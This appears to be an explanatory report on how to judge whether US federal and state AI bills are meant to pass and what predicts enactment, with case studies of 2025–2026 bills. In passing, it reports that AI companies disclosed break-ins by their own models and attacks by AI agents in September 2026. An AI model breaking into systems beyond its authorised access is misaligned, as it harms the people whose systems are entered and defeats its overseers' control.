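Gibbs and colleagues examined whether each member sponsored at least one non-viable bill in each of twenty policy areas. The chance in any one area was close to zero for most members, but nearly 20 per cent for minority-party members in the districts where that area mattered most. The estimate for majority-party members was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers measured how much an area mattered by the share of local jobs in related industries. Applied to AI, this measure would pick out a district with many software engineers but could miss one where voters fear AI but few work in related industries.

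Members furthest from their chamber's political centre were about seven percentage points more likely to message than those closest to it, though this pattern did not appear among minority-party members alone. The political scientists used distance from the centre as a proxy for distance from existing policy. They also used prices on an election betting market to estimate whether the majority would change. An expected change made no detectable difference, possibly because winning a majority is a poor proxy for being able to change a particular policy.

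In the same analysis of viable bills, local importance no longer had a significant effect, and members far from the centre sponsored fewer of these bills. So the earlier results do not just reflect who sponsors a lot of legislation.

### Checks a reader can make

The checks below are based on how Congress works and on the model by Gibbs and colleagues, who did not test these checks. Each can mislead, so it is best to use several together.

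The first step is to identify who must agree to the bill. In September 2026, a Senate bill on AI needed the support of a committee chair, 60 senators, the Speaker of the House and the president. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past the election, and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles many AI bills. According to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Cruz probably needed the administration's approval before taking up a colleague's package of AI measures.

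This check shows whether a bill can pass now, but a sponsor may be preparing for a Congress with different people in charge. Even a bill with the right backers may not pass. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought only one AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Cruz was writing it with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled.

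A sponsor's seat on the committee that gets the bill is some evidence that the bill is meant to pass, and it is easy to look up. A member of that committee can press the chair for a hearing and offer the text as an amendment at a markup. Rob Woodall, the sponsor of the Fair Tax Act, was not on the committee that received it. But AI touches commerce, defence, energy and the courts, so a serious sponsor can easily lack a seat on the relevant committee, and a committee member can write a messaging bill as easily as anyone else.

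A companion bill in the other chamber suggests some planning, because both chambers can work on it at once. But it takes little effort, since the second sponsor needs only to copy the text, and a joint announcement gets more attention than a single one.

Sponsors from the opposing party are stronger evidence that a bill is meant to pass, particularly in the Senate, where a bill normally needs votes from both parties. Recruiting them usually requires concessions. Bipartisan sponsorship is poor evidence when the two sponsors are outliers in their own parties. A left-wing Democrat and a populist Republican may agree on a position that both parties' leaders reject, in which case their sponsorship is little indication of how the other 98 senators would vote.

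Timing matters because a bill introduced weeks before an election can draw attention but has little time left for floor action. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut" by 16 September. But sponsors who wanted a law also had reason to act that month, because the wave of AI proposals followed AI companies' admissions of break-ins by their models and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic with a public warning. A late bill can also serve as a first draft for the next Congress.

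Drafting detail shows whether someone has thought about how the law would work. A reader can look for a named agency, deadlines, definitions that a court could apply and a plan to replace any rule or body that the bill removes. Gibbs and colleagues cite a bill by Mark Pocan, a Wisconsin Democrat, to abolish the immigration enforcement agency without creating a replacement. Drafting quality is still weak evidence of whether a bill is meant to pass, because every member can use the professional drafters in Legislative Counsel and sponsors often expect a committee to fix bad drafting.

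Willingness to amend is probably the best of these signs, because a sponsor who gives up a popular clause loses some favor with the audience a messaging bill is meant to please. But sponsors usually show it late, and much of the bargaining happens in private. A refusal also needs interpreting, because a sponsor who rejects an amendment that would gut the bill may want a working law more than one who accepts it.

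### The superintelligence ban and a narrower proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They called it "forthcoming legislation" in the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The text followed on 23 September.

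The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar). It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced system, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

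The sponsors describe their aim as preventing a disaster. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders build more advanced systems if they admit they are losing control. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. These statements give no sign that the sponsors would be unhappy to see the bill pass.

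However, the people who had to agree to the bill were against it. ABC News gave it "long odds" in a Congress where Republicans controlled both chambers and could not unite around much milder rules. The lead sponsors had no Republican partner. Roll Call reported that even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

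The bill's drafting also suggests, though less clearly, that it was not meant to pass. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion article, examined the bill's list of six "precursor" traits. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, which include the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that current models have that capacity, so the ban, which sounds permanent, would cover products already in use. A sponsor seeking 60 votes would probably have to rewrite this. But the bill also pauses advanced development, so Sanders and Casar may have meant to cover today's best models.

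Their comments about elections are more revealing. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) quoted Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," and reported that progressives wanted the ban to be a priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) concluded that even if the effort went nowhere, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

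The ban therefore looks like a messaging bill in the Congress that ended with 2026, with sponsors who sincerely want what it proposes. Zealots behave this way in the model. Re-election is an unlikely motive for Sanders, who was 85 and had won a new six-year term in 2024. Influence over the party's next candidates is a more plausible one. In the model, repeated effort makes a message believable, and the ban was at least Sanders's third AI bill of the year. In March he introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have halted building until Congress passed AI safeguards, and in June he introduced a bill for a public wealth fund paid for by a tax on AI companies' stock.

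Casar's position changed after the November election. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win Republican support. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar ban that would last until federal safeguards existed.

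A sponsor who wants a law would narrow the bill to attract the other party, since most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump would still hold the veto. But the change is only a statement so far. When asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar pointed back to the broad bill, which, as Reason noted, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A text with a workable definition and a Republican co-sponsor would be much better evidence that Casar expects to pass something.

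### Two bills stopped by single objections

The two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked in September, according to Lau and colleagues, were almost certainly John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act and Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent for a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch. He said it aimed to balance innovation and public safety. The Express Tribune reported that the companies would control the switch. That might make the idea easier for Republicans to accept. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis".

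Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could mean more delay. His refusal is weak evidence that he cared more about making an argument than passing a law, because Paul's offer would have removed the bill's only important requirement. An offer to limit the switch to a short list of the most capable models would have been a better test. If Kennedy had refused that too, the case for calling this a messaging bill would be stronger.

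Solender reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting their own kill-switch bill in the House. This shows members of both parties working on the same proposal, though the text may differ from Kennedy's. But Kennedy made his request when the House had little intention of acting before the election, so even if the request had succeeded, the bill would have waited there for weeks.

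Warner made a similar request on 29 September. Belmore reported that Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and that Warner promised to keep pushing after the midterms. Cruz's objection was a more serious obstacle than one from a senator with no control over the agenda because, as chair of the Commerce Committee, he could also keep an AI bill from getting a markup there. But Cruz had been writing his own bill, which gave him an obvious reason to stop someone else's from passing first, so his objection doesn't show that he opposed all federal AI safety laws.

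Neither request proves what its sponsor expected, since making one takes little effort. Warner and Kennedy's next steps would be better evidence, especially if they rewrote their bills to answer the objections. The evidence from September puts both bills somewhere between messaging bills and bills meant to pass. They had a wider potential coalition than the superintelligence ban, but no clear way to get past the people who controlled the agenda.

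### A strict bill with serious sponsors

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Its terms, set out in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, are severe. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A developer who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to prepare options for extreme cases, including nationalisation.

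Most of the other checks suggest that this bill is more seriously meant to pass than the superintelligence ban, although industry might dislike both about equally. It has lead sponsors from both parties. It gives the work to an existing department, sets a computing threshold that excludes ordinary software, and requires the programme to start within 90 days. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date also suggests serious intent, because it is a common way to reassure doubtful colleagues and does not strengthen a bill's public message.

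A year after introducing the bill, the sponsors were also still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, Solender reported. In their letter, they cited recent attacks by AI agents and argued, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Their argument fits the bill's text, which would replace voluntary testing with compulsory federal testing. A public letter just before an election is also good publicity, so it is weak evidence on its own. Together with the bill's drafting, though, it makes it more likely that the sponsors were trying to pass a law than that they were only sending a message.

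Hawley and Blumenthal may have wanted a law very much, but in September 2026 their bill was not enactable. It had gone to the Commerce Committee, where Hawley did not sit and only one of 28 members had co-sponsored it. By mid-2026 it had two co-sponsors in total and had not moved since its referral.

Its strictness alone doesn't explain this. That same month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which gave companies and some sceptical senators a possible reason to accept the new federal powers. Hawley and Blumenthal offered less to anyone who did not already want compulsory testing. A strict bill's chances depend on what its sponsors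 offer in return and whether the pivotal senators would prefer that bargain to having no federal law.

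## Weighing the features that predict enactment

Sponsors can improve a bill's chances by rewriting it, but some advantages, such as belonging to the majority party or chairing the right committee, exist before the bill is drafted. Political scientists have measured several of these features in large collections of bills on every subject. Research on AI bills is newer and more limited, and one of its main findings, that extra sponsors make a bill more likely to stall, does not hold up.

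### How the Legislative Effectiveness Score works

Much of the research on successful sponsors uses the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which measures how far a legislator's own bills get in one two-year Congress. Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, count how many of a senator's bills reach each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the Senate, and enactment. They also weight bills by importance, giving 1 to a commemorative bill, such as one that names a post office, 5 to a substantive bill, and 10 to a substantive and significant bill. A substantive bill counts as significant if the end-of-year summaries in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, mention it.

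At each stage, the senator's weighted count divided by the chamber's total gives a share, *s*. With *N* members in the chamber, the score is:

*LES* = (*N*/5) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅)

The average member therefore scores 1.

Suppose that 100 senators introduce 3,000 bills, all of them substantive. Of these, 600 get action in committee, 500 go further, 200 pass the Senate and 100 become law. Senator A introduces 30 AI bills, and none gets action in committee. A has 1 per cent of the introductions and nothing at the later stages, so the score is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2. Senator B introduces five bills, and one becomes law. B's shares are 5/3,000, 1/600, 1/500, 1/200 and 1/100, which add up to 0.0203, so the score is 0.41. B scores about twice as high with a sixth of the bills, mainly because so few bills reach the last two stages. But A still gets some credit for messaging bills, because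 introductions count towards the score.

Real scores vary a lot. Between 1973 and 2015, senators ranged from 0 to 10.2 and House members from 0 to 18.7.

The score doesn't measure obstruction. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, scored poorly despite his great influence in the Senate. The score also gives all the credit for a bill to its sponsor, which leaves out hitchhikers and other members' amendments. *Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills* (2018), which draws on experience of working in Congress, objects that such measures credit a committee chairman with a bill that 98 of 100 senators had tried to amend.

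A larger problem for anyone assessing an AI bill is that the score describes a legislator, not a bill. A senator with a score of 2 may have introduced twice as many bills as a colleague with a score of 1, with every bill equally likely to pass. The results below show which sponsors tend to get bills through, but applying them to a single bill requires a further inference.

### What the sponsor's position adds

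*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) analysed the legislative effectiveness scores of members of Congress from 1973 to 2016. *The Bipartisan Path Revisited* (Dobson, 2025) repeated the analysis for 43 state legislatures, using 401,720 bills from 2009 to 2018. It used a state version of the score, which Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman built for 97 legislative chambers, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Published and Forthcoming Papers*.

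Both analyses compare the same legislators at different times. The figure for committee chairs, for example, is how much higher members score while they hold a chair than when they don't, after controlling for other features such as party status and seniority.

| Change | US House | US Senate | State legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the majority party | +0.79 | +0.35 | +0.59 |
| Becoming a committee chair | +2.77 | +1.04 | +0.27 |
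| Serving one more term | +0.06 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.04 |
| 10 percentage points more co-sponsors from the other party | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The bonus for House chairs is very large compared with the average score of 1. Chairs decide which bills get a markup, including their own. Some of the bonus probably also comes from bills that carry the chair's name but that the committee would have moved anyway. If so, an AI bill would gain less from having a chair as its sponsor than the table suggests.

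Chairing a committee or belonging to the majority party matters less in the Senate, where individual members have more power to advance or hold up legislation. The majority figures also depend on the method. When Volden and Wiseman compared different legislators with each other instead of following the same ones over time, the House and Senate figures were much closer together, at 0.47 and 0.41. In the states, Bucchianeri and colleagues found that the majority party has more influence over lawmaking where the parties are far apart, the majority is united and control of the chamber is closely contested.

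Seniority adds little by itself, but specialising may help more. Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership* reports that the most effective members of Congress concentrate on particular policy areas, ideally ones that match their committee seats, their districts' concerns and their earlier careers. By that standard, a sponsor who has worked on technology bills for several years is a better sign than one who took up AI recently.

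These results fit what Gold's sources thought, which was that only Ted Cruz's AI safety bill had a chance before 2027 because Cruz was in the majority, chaired the relevant committee and had a Democratic partner. Bipartisan talks still stalled. Democrats take over the Senate majority and committee chairs in January 2027, so an identical bill from Cruz would lose the first two advantages.

### Support from the other party

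Harbridge-Yong and colleagues measure a member's bipartisan support as the share of co-sponsors from the opposing party, averaged across the member's bills that have co-sponsors. Their example is Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican who had two such bills in 2013–14. Democrats were two of the five co-sponsors on one bill and two of the three on the other, so his figure is the average of 40 and 67 per cent, or 53 per cent.

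An increase of one standard deviation, about 19 percentage points, adds 0.08 to a House member's score and 0.06 to a senator's. That makes the average member 6 to 8 per cent more effective. The benefit did not shrink detectably as the parties grew more polarized, though the data end in 2016.

The gains from the other party's support stop at about an even split. In the House model that allows for a curve, raising the other party's share from 10 to 50 per cent adds 0.29 to the score, but raising it from 50 to 90 per cent subtracts 0.30, so a sponsor who wins over the other party but loses their own is no better off.

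Dobson finds the same pattern in the states but overstates it, calling the effect more than four times that of an extra term and about two-thirds that of a committee chair. That comparison assumes that the share of a legislator's co-sponsors who come from the other party rises from zero to 100 percent. Dobson's own curved model implies that a legislator who made this change would end up 0.12 lower. A more realistic rise of 20 percentage points adds about 0.03, slightly less than one more term of service does.

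Harbridge-Yong and colleagues suggest that these co-sponsors signal to committee chairs that a bill will have an easier path. They also note that working with the other party often removes the provisions that party finds most onerous. If so, much of the benefit comes from rewriting the bill, and adding co-sponsors without changing it would help less. Following the same legislators over time doesn't separate the two effects, because a member may write bills that are easier to pass in one Congress than in another.

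In a 2025 article listed by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Crosson, Lorenz and Furnas estimated the political position of 1,007 bills and likewise found that moderate proposals advance further than partisan ones. Effective lawmakers wrote bills closer to the middle of the chamber even when they preferred something else. These findings are not independent of the work by Gibbs and colleagues on messaging, which also used 1,007 bills from the same Congresses.

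A percentage can also mislead when a bill has few co-sponsors. Josh Hawley's bill on compulsory testing had only two by mid-2026. One was Richard Blumenthal, so the bill's bipartisan share was at least 50 per cent, close to the ideal figure, even though it had almost no visible support.

### Two hurdles for state AI bills

Khan and colleagues analyze 1,419 state AI bills with a two-stage hurdle model. The first stage estimates each bill's chance of reaching a floor vote. The second uses only the bills that reached one and estimates their chance of becoming law. Multiplying the two gives a bill's overall chance of enactment. A feature can matter at one stage but not the other.

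Khan and colleagues identify referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier to a floor vote, and cross-party alignment as the decisive factor at enactment. Their abstract ranks these factors but gives no coefficients, so readers cannot calculate from it how much a different committee or a few more votes from the other party would help.

The model can still help a sponsor decide where to put effort. As an illustration, suppose a bill has a 20 per cent chance of a floor vote and a 60 per cent chance of becoming law if it gets one, or 12 per cent overall. Raising the second chance to 90 per cent lifts the overall chance to 18 per cent, while doubling the first lifts it to 24 per cent. When most bills never reach the floor, a sponsor often gains more by winning over one committee chair than by adding ten supporters.

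North Carolina's House Bill 934 stalled in committee without being voted down. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, the Regulatory Reform committee reported the bill favourably on 29 April 2025, and a judiciary committee approved a substitute a week later. The bill then went to the Election Law committee and stayed there. Each extra referral lowers a bill's odds of passing. If a bill has a 70 per cent chance in each of three committees, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of clearing all three is 34 per cent.

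State AI committees may help bills pass. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites research in which states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This does not contradict the result on referrals, because AI committees influence policy mainly by meeting and publishing recommendations. However, states already inclined to regulate AI may also be more likely to set up such committees.

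The finding on cross-party alignment agrees with the research on Congress. But bills that reach a floor vote are a selected group, because leaders seldom schedule bills they expect to fail. Alignment could therefore also matter at the first stage, by persuading leaders to hold a vote, even though no effect appears there in the model.

This second hurdle may be getting higher. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Early AI votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI, while votes on economic development bills showed no clear party pattern. *How new issues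 become polarized* also describes partisan divisions beginning to harden as AI becomes its own policy field.

The evidence is less clear on whether an AI bill is more likely to pass in one party's states. Parinandi and colleagues found that states under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, but the result was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI laws by September 2025, 62 per cent of them from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62 per cent, so those states passed no more than their proportional share. The count also came before California's governor had acted on most of that year's bills.

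### Whether more sponsors make a federal bill stall

For the 2025 poster on 150 federal AI bills, Khan and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each of twelve features changed a bill's odds of stalling. The features were eight subject categories, the sponsor's party, the chamber, whether the bill was bipartisan, and the number of sponsors.

Only the number of sponsors had a *p*-value below 0.05. Its *p*-value was 0.027, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 2.7 per cent of the time if sponsors made no difference. Its coefficient was 0.807, so each additional unit multiplies the odds of stalling by 2.2. The poster doesn't define the unit, but it is probably a rescaled number of sponsors, because if it were one sponsor, ten more would multiply the odds by more than 3,000.

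The abstract of *From Proposals to Enactment* reports "statistically significant evidence" that more sponsors hurt a bill's progress, but there are several reasons to doubt this claim.

Only three of the 150 bills passed, too few for any model to estimate how twelve features affect passage. The regression therefore predicts stalling instead, and the meaning of its coefficients depends heavily on which bills the stalled ones are compared with. If "stalled" means the 89 bills stuck in committee, the others include 26 that saw no action after introduction and 14 that expired. Only 17 of the others reached a calendar, passed or lost a vote. A positive coefficient for sponsor count could then mean that bills with many sponsors are more likely to reach a committee than bills with few. If "stalled" instead means every bill without a final outcome, the comparison group is only four bills.

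A bill's age is a likely confounder, because older bills have had longer to collect co-sponsors and longer to stall. Controversy could have a similar effect, because a bill on a prominent issue attracts both co-sponsors and organised opponents. The model includes subject categories but no measure of a bill's age or the opposition to it.

The result (*p* = 0.027) also misses the significance threshold that Khan and colleagues say they used in the poster, which was 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with twelve tests the threshold becomes 0.0042. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of at least one *p*-value of 0.027 or lower.

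The printed *p*-values probably do not already include the correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by twelve and caps it at 1. After correction, several weak results would normally appear as exactly 1, but the largest printed value is 0.83. If the printed values were corrected, all twelve features would have had original *p*-values below 0.07, including features whose coefficients are close to zero.

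The poster says its finding agrees with earlier political science, but the larger studies don't support it. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that the average number of co-sponsors has no significant effect in either chamber once the model includes the other features, and they cite earlier work in which larger coalitions *helped* bills in committee. The poster's own estimate suggests that bipartisan bills stall less (−0.328), but this is very weak evidence (*p* = 0.57).

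The claim has nevertheless spread to *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, whose abstract lists "multi-sponsor coordination challenges" among the primary correlates of stalling. The paper covers federal AI bills from the same years as the poster and repeats its action rate of 4.23 per cent. It should therefore not count as independent confirmation, and sponsors have no good reason to turn co-sponsors away.

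### Which subjects get through

State AI bills vary widely by subject. The table uses MultiState's count, published in summer 2025, and Brennen's figures for companion chatbots in 2026.

| Subject | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 22.6% |
| Government use of AI, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20.3% |
| Health care, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 10.8% |
| All other AI subjects, 2025 | 632 | at most 28 | at most 4.4% |
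| Companion chatbots, to July 2026 | over 100 | 14 | under 14% |

According to MultiState, the 68 laws dealt with sexual deepfakes, but the 301 bills also include political deepfakes and digital replicas, which are authorised AI copies of a person. The enactment rate for sexual deepfakes alone must therefore be higher than 22.6 per cent. The exact number of laws is uncertain, because MultiState also gives 68 as the total for all deepfake bills while listing replica laws in four states.

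The row for other subjects is what remains after subtracting the other categories from MultiState's totals (1,080 bills, under 11 per cent enacted), assuming that no bill belongs to two categories. Its enactment rate understates the final rate, because California enacted several AI laws that autumn. Even so, the average for all AI bills overstates the chances of most kinds of AI bill, because deepfake bills raise it.

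In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the Brookings researchers group subjects differently, under the themes of protecting individuals, safeguarding information and governing AI systems. In their later analysis, Denford and colleagues found that 38.6 per cent of governance bills had passed, against 15.5 per cent of bills on transparency and trust. Bills on protecting individuals had the lowest pass rate. They suggest that governance bills did well because they mostly build institutions and meet little ideological resistance, which fits MultiState's result for government use of AI.

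California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety bills, but there is no matching count of introductions to calculate a useful enactment rate from. All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, so their record is weak evidence of a frontier bill's chances under divided government. No frontier bill had become federal law by early December 2026.

Narrow liability bills seem more likely to pass than broad ones. A Pennsylvania bill described in MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* would have made those who deploy AI liable for physical injuries, price-fixing, discrimination, copyright violations and other wrongs. Such a bill gives nearly every industry a reason to oppose it. California's AB 316, which became law in 2025, only stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Two bills are too few to establish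 a pattern, but a legislator who wants some liability law would do better to start from the California model.

### Why some subjects do better

Sexual deepfake bills have several advantages. Their victims are identifiable and sympathetic, the rules cover one kind of conduct, and much of the burden falls on offenders who have no lobbyists. MultiState calls the subject "an easy target for state lawmakers". Because deepfake bills have all these advantages, their success can't show which one matters most.

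Other subjects partly separate the effect of visible victims from that of industry opposition. Health care bills also have identifiable victims, such as patients whose insurer uses an algorithm to refuse treatment, but they pass at half the rate of deepfake bills. Bills on government use of AI rarely have a well-known victim, yet they pass at almost the same rate as deepfake bills. Both deepfake and government-use bills require little of private companies. Health care bills burden insurers and providers, and chatbot bills burden technology companies, which may be why they pass less often, despite the attention to children harmed by chatbots. Industry opposition therefore looks like a better explanation than the visibility of victims, though this comparison covers only four subjects and nobody has measured the opposition to each.

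Opposition can weaken a bill without lowering the enactment rate. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* describes how resistance from business groups, governors and Republicans in Washington killed some bills and forced changes to others. According to MultiState, Arizona and Connecticut legislators removed provisions on AI in insurance decisions from two health bills that later became law.

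Companies do not always oppose AI legislation. One North Carolina legislator quoted in *Between Niti and Nyaya* described companies as "begging for guardrails", while another warned about the "enormous influence" of the large model providers. Denford and colleagues found fewer failed AI bills in states with strong business environments, and suggest that companies there supply expertise and help refine bills. They looked for combinations of six conditions across 50 states. Even if each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, more than there are states, so this result is best treated as a hypothesis.

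A bill's cost probably affects its chances of enactment less than who pays and when. Texas enacted laws requiring its agencies to inventory their AI systems and train staff, even though these cost public money. Frontier safety bills are harder to justify because, as Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argues, rules for future technology impose their costs first and deliver their benefits later. The article adds that warnings that don't come true make officials doubt later ones. The break-ins by AI models that companies disclosed in September 2026 gave safety advocates a present harm to cite, which should make these bills easier to justify. State frontier bills also face direct opposition from the federal government, as the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

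Economic conditions may also affect enactment. Parinandi and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. They attribute this to legislators' fear of looking inattentive to jobs and prices. That explanation is untested, and their data cover only 27 enacted bills from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic.

Narrow scope helps some bills but is not enough by itself. Texas's HB 149 began as a comprehensive AI bill, but legislators cut it back before it passed. The final version still included limits on the state's own use of AI. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) found in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* that most state efforts in 2025 dealt with concrete problems, such as how agencies use AI and how to protect children. But most bills that year failed, so many narrow ones must have failed too. Narrowing a bill is most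 likely to help when it removes a burden that somebody powerful objects to.

### The features compared

The ratings below combine the size and quality of the studies with how directly they bear on whether a bill becomes law.

| Feature | Direction | Strength of evidence | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor chairs a committee | Helps, most of all in the US House | Strong, though part of the effect may come from the choice of bills | Bills in general |
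| Sponsor is in the majority party | Helps | Strong | Bills in general |
| Sponsor has served longer | Helps slightly | Moderate; unclear in the US Senate | Bills in general |
| Larger share of co-sponsors from the other party | Helps, up to about half | Strong for a small effect | Bills in general; the state AI study agrees on direction |
| More co-sponsors in total | No clear effect | Moderate; the finding that they cause stalling is very weak | Both |
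| Proposal close to the chamber's political middle | Helps | Moderate | Bills in general |
| Referral to a specialist committee | Hinders a floor vote | Tentative, with no effect size | State AI bills |
| Subject is sexual deepfakes or government use of AI | Helps | Moderate | State AI bills |
| Visible victims | May help | Weak; health care bills are a counterexample | State AI bills |
| Organised industry opposition | Hinders | Moderate, but nobody has measured it directly | State AI bills |
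| Costs come before benefits | Probably hinders | Weak; mostly argument | AI policy in general |
| Narrow scope | Helps if it removes opposition | Weak | State AI bills |
| High unemployment or inflation | Hinders | Weak | State AI bills, 2018–2022 |

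## Finding the route a federal AI bill can take

A sponsor with votes in both parties still has to choose a route through Congress, and that choice determines whose consent the bill needs. Sponsors of federal AI measures have tried four routes: seeking passage with almost no opposition, using the budget process known as reconciliation, attaching the text to the annual defence bill, and following regular order, in which committees approve a bill and each chamber then votes on it as a standalone bill.

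### Passing a bill that nobody blocks

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after the victim reports it. Ted Cruz introduced it in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December. House leaders put it into a year-end spending package, but the package collapsed after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

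Cruz and Klobuchar tried again in January 2025. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, under suspension of the rules. Trump signed it in May, and Legisletter's *AI Regulation* describes it as the one AI bill that is already law. This time the sponsors had nearly two years left in the Congress instead of a few weeks, and Melania Trump was campaigning for the bill. Meta, Google and Snap also supported it, although platforms like theirs would have to remove the images. Digital rights groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to take down lawful images, but no senator objected.

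A single objection would have stopped it. In June 2024 Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked the DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan bill on the same kind of images, Axios (2024) reported. That bill, which would let victims of deepfakes sue for up to $250,000, passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Legisletter. An objection may therefore only delay a bill, but a delay near the end of a Congress often kills it.

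Suppose that each of 100 senators has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a bill, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 per cent. If each senator's chance of objecting is 5 per cent, the chance that nobody objects falls below 1 per cent. Real senators influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why broad support is not enough on this route.

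Unanimous consent in the Senate suits narrow bills against conduct that nobody wants to defend. It is poorly suited to bills that impose duties on AI developers, because at least one senator is likely to think the duties too broad or to prefer another bill, as John Kennedy and Mark Warner found in September 2026. In the House, the committee chair and the majority leadership can keep a bill off the floor, and a bill brought up under suspension of the rules needs the support of two-thirds of those voting.

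Much of the progress on this route happens in private, because Senate leaders usually ask every office about objections before anyone speaks on the floor. A lopsided committee vote is a useful public sign that a bill is advancing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act 49 to 1 three weeks before the House passed it. A place on the House majority leader's weekly list of suspension bills is a stronger sign, because leaders rarely list a bill they expect to fail.

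### Fitting AI policy into a budget bill

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass changes to taxes and spending by a simple majority, because the law behind it prevents filibusters by limiting debate. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change revenue or spending by set amounts. Any senator can then challenge a provision under the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions that have no budget effect or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to their policy purpose. The parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep one that does.

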